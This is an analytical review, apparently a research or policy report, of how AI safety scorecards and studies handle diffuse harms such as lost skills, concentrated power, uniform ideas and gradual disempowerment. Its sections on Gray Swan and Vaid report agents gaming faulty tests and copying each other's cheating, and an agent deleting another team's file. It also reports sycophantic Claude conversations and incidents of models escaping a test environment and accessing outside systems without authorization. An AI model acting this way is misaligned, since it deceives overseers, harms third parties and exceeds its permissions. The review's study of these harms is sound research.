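None of the headings in the first nine chapters of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card refers to the loss of human skills, the concentration of power or the uniformity of information. The tenth chapter covers the dangerous capabilities in the company's safety framework. Headings are imperfect evidence, since the mental-health evaluation could include a test of whether users become too reliant on the model. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card, so Anthropic's card may cover subjects that his commentary omits. A few cards from two companies are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry, especially developers that publish almost nothing.

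This absence is partly due to timing, since a system card comes out before the public could have lost skills by relying on the model. The card could report what happened to users of earlier models, or the developer could publish a follow-up a year later. Such follow-ups seem uncommon even for the easier subjects. Of the 248 later sources that Reuel and colleagues collected, only 37 contained a developer's results for its own models, and their search did not cover effects on society as a whole.

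## Do company safety scorecards count systemic and long-term risks?

A benchmark can only find harm in what a model does during the test. A company scorecard can also consider the company's lobbying, military contracts and plans for more powerful AI, so it ought to cover diffuse risks better. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators.

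The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the indicators into six domains and gave the evidence to a panel of seven outside experts. The panelists gave each company one letter grade per domain and could decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. For most domains, only some of the panelists gave grades, depending on their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

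Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, but outsiders can't tell how much any single indicator counts because the panelists' individual grades are confidential. This means they can't separate the effect of weights from the effects of scope and measurement, the way Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings.

### What the indicators record

The table sorts the 37 indicators by what a panelist would mainly be looking at.

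| What the indicator records | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or practice (what the company has promised or set up) | 22 | Risk thresholds, outside testing before release, rewards for people who find flaws |
| Disclosure (what it publishes or reports) | 8 | System prompts, answers to the institute's survey |
| Test result (how its models score) | 4 | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, TrustLLM |
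| Record of events (what has happened) | 3 | Safety incidents, treatment of whistleblowers, lobbying on AI laws |

Some indicators fit more than one row. For example, the one on military use covers both a company's contracts and its rules about them. Even if a few indicators moved to other rows, policies and practices would still be by far the largest group.

The count resembles the ESG ratings that tracked companies' aspirations more closely than their performance. But it doesn't show that the index has the same bias, because panelists can weigh a single bad event heavily. They seem to have done so with xAI, which got an F for current harms. They cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children.

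Few of the 37 indicators bear on diffuse risks. Watermarking, which marks text or images as AI-generated, could help protect shared information. Other indicators concern companies' lobbying power over governments, AI's role in life-and-death military decisions, and whether people will keep control of future AI systems. All of these examine how a company addresses or contributes to a problem. None of the indicators tracks how far people have lost skills, how concentrated power has become or how uniform information is.

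### Omissions the institute admits

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges much of this. Its list of harms that benchmarks fail to capture includes the erosion of users' cognitive independence, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental damage. It concludes that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm", and says it intends to cover more hard-to-measure harms.

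The same list includes suicides and other deaths linked to chatbots, but the index partly covers those. An indicator added this year tracks serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and panelists cited a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of teenager Adam Raine. A death leaves a much clearer local trace than a gradual decline in millions of people's ability to think for themselves.

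According to the institute, many of the missing harms are difficult to "quantify, attribute, or compare consistently across companies". It also says it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This rule excludes some risks that aren't diffuse. For instance, the index doesn't assess how much companies spend on preventing model theft, because they rarely disclose this spending.

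### A seventh domain

A harm can be easy to measure and still be useless for comparing companies. Suppose the institute added a seventh domain for long-term effects on society, and every company scored zero because none had done anything about them. Each company's new score would be:

New score = (6 × old score + 0) / 7

The last column of the table changes one assumption: OpenAI does enough to earn a B, worth 3.0, while the others stay at zero.

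| Company | Present score | All score zero in the new domain | OpenAI alone gets a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.95 | 2.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

If all nine companies score zero, each keeps six-sevenths of its old score and the ranking doesn't change. It also wouldn't change if they all got a B. Someone who only wants to rank companies therefore has little reason to include a risk that they all handle equally well or badly.

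The index's panelists grade against fixed standards, so the extra zero would lower Anthropic's overall grade from a C+ to a C even though the ranking wouldn't change. The lower grade would be informative to a reader who wanted to know whether any company was doing well enough.

The new domain would also start to affect the ranking as soon as one company acted. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if it led by more than 6 × (2.66 − 2.28) = 2.28 grade points in the new domain, as it does in the last column. In terms of the multitask model, the institute would be scoring work that it had not scored before.

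Companies are also unlikely to all score the same on every diffuse risk. A company with hundreds of millions of users probably contributes more to the concentration of power than Mistral does, and a market-share indicator could show the difference. Still, one new domain couldn't lift Mistral, which is last with 0.33, above Anthropic, because Mistral would need to outscore Anthropic in that domain by about 14 grade points on a scale that ends at 4.3.

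### Existential safety and military use

The index's existential safety domain already works rather like the invented one. It covers extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Without this domain, the top three would have overall scores of roughly 2.9, 2.4 and 2.2, and the top four would stay in the same order. The institute still includes the domain because it considers planning for these risks a pressing need, and it presents the poor grades as a main finding.

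Nobody can measure whether a company would keep control of an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the panelists judged each company's published strategy, monitoring of the models it uses internally, safety research and support for outside researchers. They found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but ranked them above the rest for their research and support for outside researchers. Some panelists questioned whether this was the right kind of research. One argued that "detection is not prevention", so interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy.

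Experts can grade a subject that has no agreed measurement, but it is unclear how reliable their grades are. The institute doesn't publish how far the panelists agreed with each other, and it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgments. The domain also leaves out a good deal, including whether a company makes its users less able to think for themselves, which could happen even if the company had an excellent plan for controlling a superhuman AI.

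The military-use indicator, also new in 2026, shows that a scorecard can cover a subject that has little effect on its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, but the panelists explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Anthropic still received the highest grade for current harms, a B−.

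If the nine indicators for current harms counted equally, moving from the worst to the best possible result on military use would raise a company's domain grade by about 0.48 (4.3 / 9) and its overall score by only 0.08, compared with a gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Existential safety has its own domain, so it can change the overall score by up to 0.72. How much a hard-to-measure subject counts therefore depends partly on whether the publisher makes it a domain or one indicator among many.

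### Four narrower scorecards

Four other scorecards rely on fewer kinds of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents the ratings of SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on what they disclose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, which the research group EuroSafeAI released in September. The newest is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI security.

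| Scorecard | What it grades | Evidence | Closest it comes to diffuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 65 criteria for written commitments | Whether companies look for unknown risks |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies | 100 indicators of disclosure | What companies choose to reveal |
| Systemic Risk Index | 18 models from nine companies | 19 benchmarks | Requests for help with mass manipulation |
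| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Individual models, with 78 reports so far | 17 benchmarks | Flattery and manipulative design |

On SaferAI's scale of 0% to 100%, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the documents promise, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, and would score badly if it acted responsibly but wrote little. They disclose that they helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

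The assessors expected a company's safety framework to cover four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four. A company could cover them all without mentioning the loss of skills or the concentration of power.

Another criterion could expose such a gap because it measures whether a company has a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has identified. Every company scored 10% or less. Although this criterion barely distinguishes the companies, Stelling and colleagues included it and reported the result prominently. They compare AI companies' practices with those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and this outside standard gives them a reason to report failures that all the companies share.

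Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. OpenAI and Meta publish inclusion criteria that require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A loss of skill that took ten years and could be reversed through retraining would fail the last criterion. Since the researchers check whether commitments exist, not whether they are good, a company could get credit for clearly stating a rule that excludes most diffuse risks.

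The Transparency Index relies on judgments that are easier to check. Two members of its team independently scored each of the 13 companies on all 100 indicators, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, compared with about 85% in the two earlier editions. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two scorers who each awarded half of the points at random would still agree half of the time. After seeing their first results, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators each, so the final scores partly reflect how much effort they put into replying. Because the index measures disclosure, a company that reports serious harm may get the same credit as one that reports very little harm.

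### Society-wide harms in tests of single models

EuroSafeAI's index uses "systemic risk" in the sense of the EU's AI Act. Emmerson and colleagues took the index's four categories from the Act's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They selected 1,188 test items from the 19 benchmarks. They reworded each item, put it in a different style or frame, and asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed the request in an invented workplace where the model had a job to do and documents to read.

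The worst-case score counts only a model's lowest result on each item. Models scored about 15 to 37 points lower on this measure than on average. A risk that appears under only one wording of a question still leaves a local trace, but a test that uses a single fixed wording might miss it.

The manipulation category includes changes in the beliefs of whole populations, which would be a diffuse harm. In one test item, a user asks for an AI system that spreads coordinated propaganda against feminist movements, and the assessor can see whether the model helps. But the test could not detect a shift in public opinion that nobody had asked for.

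Manipulation was also the hardest category to rewrite without changing the test. A human checker judged that 67% of the sampled rewrites for manipulation still tested the original harm, compared with 79% for weapons, 92% for cyberattacks and 96% for loss of control. These percentages are rough because the sample had only 24 rewrites per category.

The index lets readers decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If s is the safety score and c is the capability score, both out of 100, the result is:

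Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The reader sets the weight w between 0 and 1. For a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, the result is 80 when w is 0, about 57 when w is 0.5, and 40 when w is 1. Anyone can change w and see how the ranking of the models changes, whereas the Future of Life Institute's weights are hidden in the panelists' judgments. In both approaches, no choice of weights can make up for a risk that has no indicator.

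Readers may not notice what a score leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the index and then answer a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The sample was small and recruited by convenience, but the result is a reason to be cautious about publishing a grade under the heading "systemic risk".

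An earlier scorecard from the same group, EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity*, graded 17 models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests. The group labels these results preliminary. These subjects matter to society as a whole, but the grades are again based on what individual models write. A model could endorse democracy in every reply while the company that owns it gained dangerous influence over elected governments.

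Gray Swan's tracker also consists of test results, some of which concern harm to people other than the user. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The user may not have noticed the damage, but anyone who read the run's log could find it.

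Gray Swan's tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) are closer to the slow harms. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. Both tests could serve as proxies for people's growing dependence on AI.

### Different rankings of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute and EuroSafeAI graded the same nine companies, and SaferAI graded five of them.

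| Company | Future of Life Institute | EuroSafeAI | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 73.5 (1st) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 67.5 (2nd) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 50.9 (5th) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 33.9 (7th) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (5th) | 59.3 (4th) | Not graded |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (6th) | 48.3 (6th) | Not graded |
| xAI | 0.65 (7th) | 59.6 (3rd) | 16% |
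| DeepSeek | 0.47 (8th) | 31.6 (8th) | Not graded |
| Mistral | 0.33 (9th) | 17.9 (9th) | Not graded |

One way to compare the two full rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Google DeepMind's ranks differ by two places, Meta's by three, Z.ai's by one and xAI's by four, so D is 4 + 9 + 1 + 16 = 30 and ρ is 0.75. Two random orders of nine companies would agree this well less than one time in 20.

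The agreement comes entirely from the top two and bottom two companies, which have the same ranks on both lists. The lists tend to rank the middle five in opposite orders (ρ = −0.5). These figures are fragile because there are so few companies. Leaving out one of the nine gives an overall correlation between 0.64 and 0.88, depending on which one.

xAI has the largest difference in rank, and the scope of the two scorecards probably explains most of it. The institute's panelists found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and failed it on three of the six domains, while EuroSafeAI examined only how two of its models behaved in tests. Both could be right. A company can have poor safety management and models that do fairly well on benchmarks.

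SaferAI ranks the five companies that both scorecards cover in the same order as the institute, except that it puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Meta's more explicit commitments on modeling threats and monitoring released models, and to Google DeepMind's greater use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The two scorecards are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence in its safety frameworks domain. The assessments were also made at different times. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic had replaced by the time the institute's panel met.

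A company's score can depend as much on which models are tested as on which subjects are covered. EuroSafeAI's score for Meta comes from Llama 4 Maverick and the small Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be a poor guide to the company's current products. On Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A grade for Google based on only one of these models would vary considerably with the model chosen.

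## Can harms spread over many people or many years be measured?

Company scorecards leave out lost skills, uniform ideas and concentrated power, and these harms may be impossible to measure. The strongest case that they can't be measured comes from two accounts of how AI could slowly cause a catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system attacking them or even malfunctioning. The argument has six steps:

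1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does most of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
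5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to influence the law.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable to meet their basic needs.

Taxation is one example of the third step. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. Taxes on AI profits could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments also need people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders.

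Safety tests would not detect this process, because each model could be doing what its users asked. If a tax office replaced its clerks with an AI system that made fewer mistakes, the public would get a better service, and an assessor would be right to pass the model. Economic statistics might not reveal the process either, since in one version of the scenario people grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions.

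The weakest premise is that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Opposition would make a quiet, steady decline less likely, though it might not make things better, and Jedlička thinks it could lead to major social conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion, and that a remedy can move the problem somewhere else. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. These are good reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail. The loss of influence would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)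 points out that people would need to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

### Accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each cause limited harm, and these harms worsen one another as they spread through the parts of society the systems affect. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

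Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Developers already test whether models help with cyberattacks or manipulation, so an assessor could find many of the component harms in advance. But the interaction between these harms leaves no local trace. Testing a model could not show how much worse a blackout would be if the public no longer believed official announcements.

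The least convincing step is the last one, in which society never recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections would help damage spread, but that doesn't explain why nobody could repair it, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

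Jedlička also criticizes both accounts for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. That is too harsh on Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and expects a collapse only when they can no longer contain the damage. But she does not say at what threshold that happens, so a researcher who found that public trust had fallen by a tenth could not tell whether the drop was temporary or a sign of approaching collapse.

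### Disempowering conversations

Researchers can already measure some of the smaller harms that might lead to either catastrophe, though nobody can observe the catastrophes themselves yet. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

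They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In some severe cases, Claude told users they were right to think they were under surveillance. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them.

Severe cases were rare. According to The Decoder, the risk of false beliefs was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, the risk to moral judgment in 1 in 2,100, and the risk of handing over decisions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

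A low rate can still mean many cases. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. They found evidence of actual harm less often, with signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

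The rates could also be wrong in the other direction. When the researchers checked the classifier, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But one level separates "moderate" from "severe", and severe cases are so rare that misjudging a few conversations in every 10,000 could change the total a great deal.

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. The increase occurred even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. The increase coincided roughly with Anthropic's release of new models, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if better models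 give users fewer mistakes to complain about, personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A company that tracked only satisfaction could therefore mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

Anyone who read one of the severe conversations could see what was wrong with it, so these cases do leave a local trace. But their frequency and trend became visible only in a very large sample. Because the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, they can't tell whether a thousand such conversations came from a thousand people or from one.

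The study also does not measure gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, because a person could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in a society where human votes no longer affected anything.

### Reliance and loss of skill

Several experiments have tested how people work without AI after using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance while they had it, but once they had to work alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up.

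How people use AI help may matter more than how often they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse afterwards. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how many requests they made. However, weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help.

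*Brainrot* (2026) argues that people overlook deskilling as a risk of AI, and cites a trial with 52 novice software engineers. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), those with access to AI learned less about a programming library. The library was new to them, so the trial did not test whether AI makes people lose skills they already have.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a four-week study in which people's accuracy just after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else, such as boredom, could have caused the decline. Another study found that AI helped people while they were using it, and it detected no later loss of skill. The trials show a short-term effect, but they do not establish that it lasts.

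The best-known evidence of a lasting loss of skill is the clinical study of tumour detection that Bengio and colleagues cite. After AI was introduced, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding contested because the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The average number of growths found per procedure also did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled.

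Even good doctors miss some growths, so a single miss could not show that a doctor had lost skill. Any loss became visible only when researchers compared many procedures.

### Uniformity of ideas

The petition website Change.org provided an unusually good test of whether AI makes people's writing more alike. In October 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to a writing tool built on an OpenAI model. Australians had to wait another eleven weeks. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and calculated:

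Effect = (change in the US, Britain and Canada) − (change in Australia)

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the growing use of ChatGPT, cancels out. The method assumes that without the tool, petitions in the four countries would have followed similar trends, as they had before its launch.

To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model to turn each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that petitions with similar content got similar lists. They compared every pair of petitions from the same country and week. The average similarity rose by 0.056 from 0.240, or 23%.

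Petitions also became about 50% longer and used a more varied vocabulary, and independent raters considered them better written and more persuasive. But they were no more likely to attract comments or signatures. An assessor who read the tool's petitions one at a time would probably have rated the tool well. The researchers saw the growing similarity only when they compared petitions with each other.

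More similar petitions don't necessarily mean more similar opinions. Everyone also used the same tool with the same hidden instructions, so the effect might be weaker where people use different tools.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomized study of students, found that access to AI changed the similarity of their essays by only 0.003, or 0.4%, which could easily be chance. Without AI, the average similarity was already 0.788, so there was less room for AI to increase it. It may have been high because the students wrote about the same reading material.

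*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools had more successful careers, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and 22% less engagement between scientists. Each scientist can therefore have a good reason to adopt a tool that narrows science as a whole. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) similarly argues that such incentives may spread uniformity even when people know it harms the group.

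### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also influence each other, which a test of one agent alone would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could either report the fault or break its instructions by writing code to trick the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

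Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbors submitted in the previous round. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat every time and 64 to submit honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

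Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the neighbors were the cause, but smaller experiments that varied what an agent saw are better evidence. Seeing a single cheat by a teammate marked as accepted raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

An assessor could find this weakness without running 256 agents, by showing a single agent a teammate's successful cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. Vaid also found that lone agents cheated more often when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted: 30 of 68 did so, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence. Measuring how far the cheating spread, however, required testing networks of agents.

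The rates may not apply to other models or tasks. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any experiment that included it.

### Who has the data, and who is responsible?

| Harm | Visible only in aggregate | Who had the data | Attributable to one company? |
|---|---|---|---|
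| Disempowering conversations | How common they are, and the trend | Anthropic | The conversations, yes; the increase, not clearly |
| Loss of skill | Worse average performance without AI | Clinics and researchers | In an experiment with one tool, yes; in daily life, seldom |
| Similar petitions | Similarity between petitions | Researchers, from a public website | Yes, Change.org's tool |
| Narrower science | Range of topics studied | Researchers, from published papers | No |
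| Cheating among agents | How far it spreads | Vaid; in practice, whoever runs the agents | When all agents use one model, mostly |

These harms therefore leave a measurable trace, although the evidence that they are serious or lasting is much weaker for skill loss than for similar petitions. Anyone can collect petitions, but only Anthropic had the data to count the conversations with Claude. It published its classification instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own users.

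Effects were easiest to attribute to a tool when some people had it and others did not. Change.org's launch created such a comparison by accident, and Liu created one by random assignment. Researchers will find fewer natural comparisons as AI use becomes almost universal. They can still withhold AI from people for an hour, but they could hardly do so for the ten years that a serious loss of skill might take to develop.

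### Concentration of power

Researchers have plenty of data on the concentration of power but no agreed way to turn it into a measure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organizations that supply, fund or use AI. The map can show which companies many others depend on for chips, money or models, but it leaves out private deals. The search also began with 36 major model developers, so the map is most detailed around them and could make them look more central than they are.

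One standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. The score depends on which market one measures. If four equal chatbot companies all bought their chips from one supplier, the chatbot market would score 2,500 and the chip market 10,000.

Even a high concentration score doesn't prove that a company has power over its market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites economists who stress that the reason for the concentration matters. A company may have won its customers with a better product and could lose them to a rival next year.

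Market share is also a poor measure of political or military power, since a company with few customers could still run a government's surveillance system. Comparing countries is just as hard. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China could appear to grow on one metric and shrink on another that seems to measure the same thing.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues write in *The AI Power Disparity Index* that researchers have paid little attention to measuring AI-related power concretely. They propose an index but have not yet turned it into specific indicators.

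Researchers are even further from being able to measure humanity's overall influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. They acknowledge that there is no outside standard for judging how well many of these systems serve people.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a formula for cultural influence that combines the human share of cultural production, the human share of decisions about what to distribute, the amount of contact between people, and the diversity of AI-made culture. Each country or region chooses its own weights. Suppose a country scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 on the four parts. Its total is 0.55 with equal weights, but 0.74 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2.

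Better data could make the four scores more accurate, but it would not settle how much weight each should get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, is partly a value judgment.

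## Is difficulty of measurement the reason for the gaps?

Researchers have measured how much more alike petitions became after people started writing them with AI, and have made some progress on measuring lost skills. Safety assessments still cover neither harm, so difficulty of measurement can't be the only reason for the gaps. At least four other explanations are possible: other risks may be more severe, companies may avoid embarrassing or unprofitable subjects, society-wide effects may be someone else's responsibility, and legal requirements may mainly cover other things.

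### Measurability as a condition

At least one company makes measurability an explicit condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria, including measurability. A risk counts as measurable if OpenAI can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", even if nobody measures the harm itself.

OpenAI applied the criterion to nuclear weapons in 2025, when it moved them from the risks it tracks to a list of subjects for further research. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Few harms would be worse than a nuclear explosion, so low severity can't explain the decision. But OpenAI also pointed out that nuclear material is very hard to get, which makes the risk less likely as well as harder to test.

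Gradual disempowerment would probably fail the same criterion, because no known test of a model's capabilities closely tracks it. It would meet OpenAI's requirements that a harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, since a permanent loss of human influence could not be remedied.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". These are the first and third of the rival explanations, and OpenAI's stated reasons did not include difficulty of measurement.

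*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the criteria may change.

### Severity

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It also argues that a new kind of disaster may require strong safeguards before it has happened. On this view, the lack of any AI-assisted biological attack does not justify ending tests for that risk.

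There is now a short record of AI cyberattacks and loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

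Severity explains the attention to biological weapons well, but it explains the neglect of gradual disempowerment poorly, because disempowerment could be at least as bad. Disempowerment may be less likely or further away, which might explain the neglect, but there is no reliable estimate of the probability of either risk.

A harm can also be severe in total but small for each person. If AI made a billion people less skilled and each therefore lost $300 of income, the total loss of $300 billion would exceed OpenAI's threshold. The framework would still exclude the harm if it built up slowly and people could retrain.

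### Commercial incentives

Companies may also avoid a subject because the results would embarrass them or bring in no business. The Georgetown University research center CSET (2025) notes that AI companies have mostly not defined how much risk is acceptable, which makes it easy for commercial interests to interfere with caution. It cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Since some companies do test for these risks, difficulty of measurement is not a good excuse for the rest, although a small company may lack the money or the experts.

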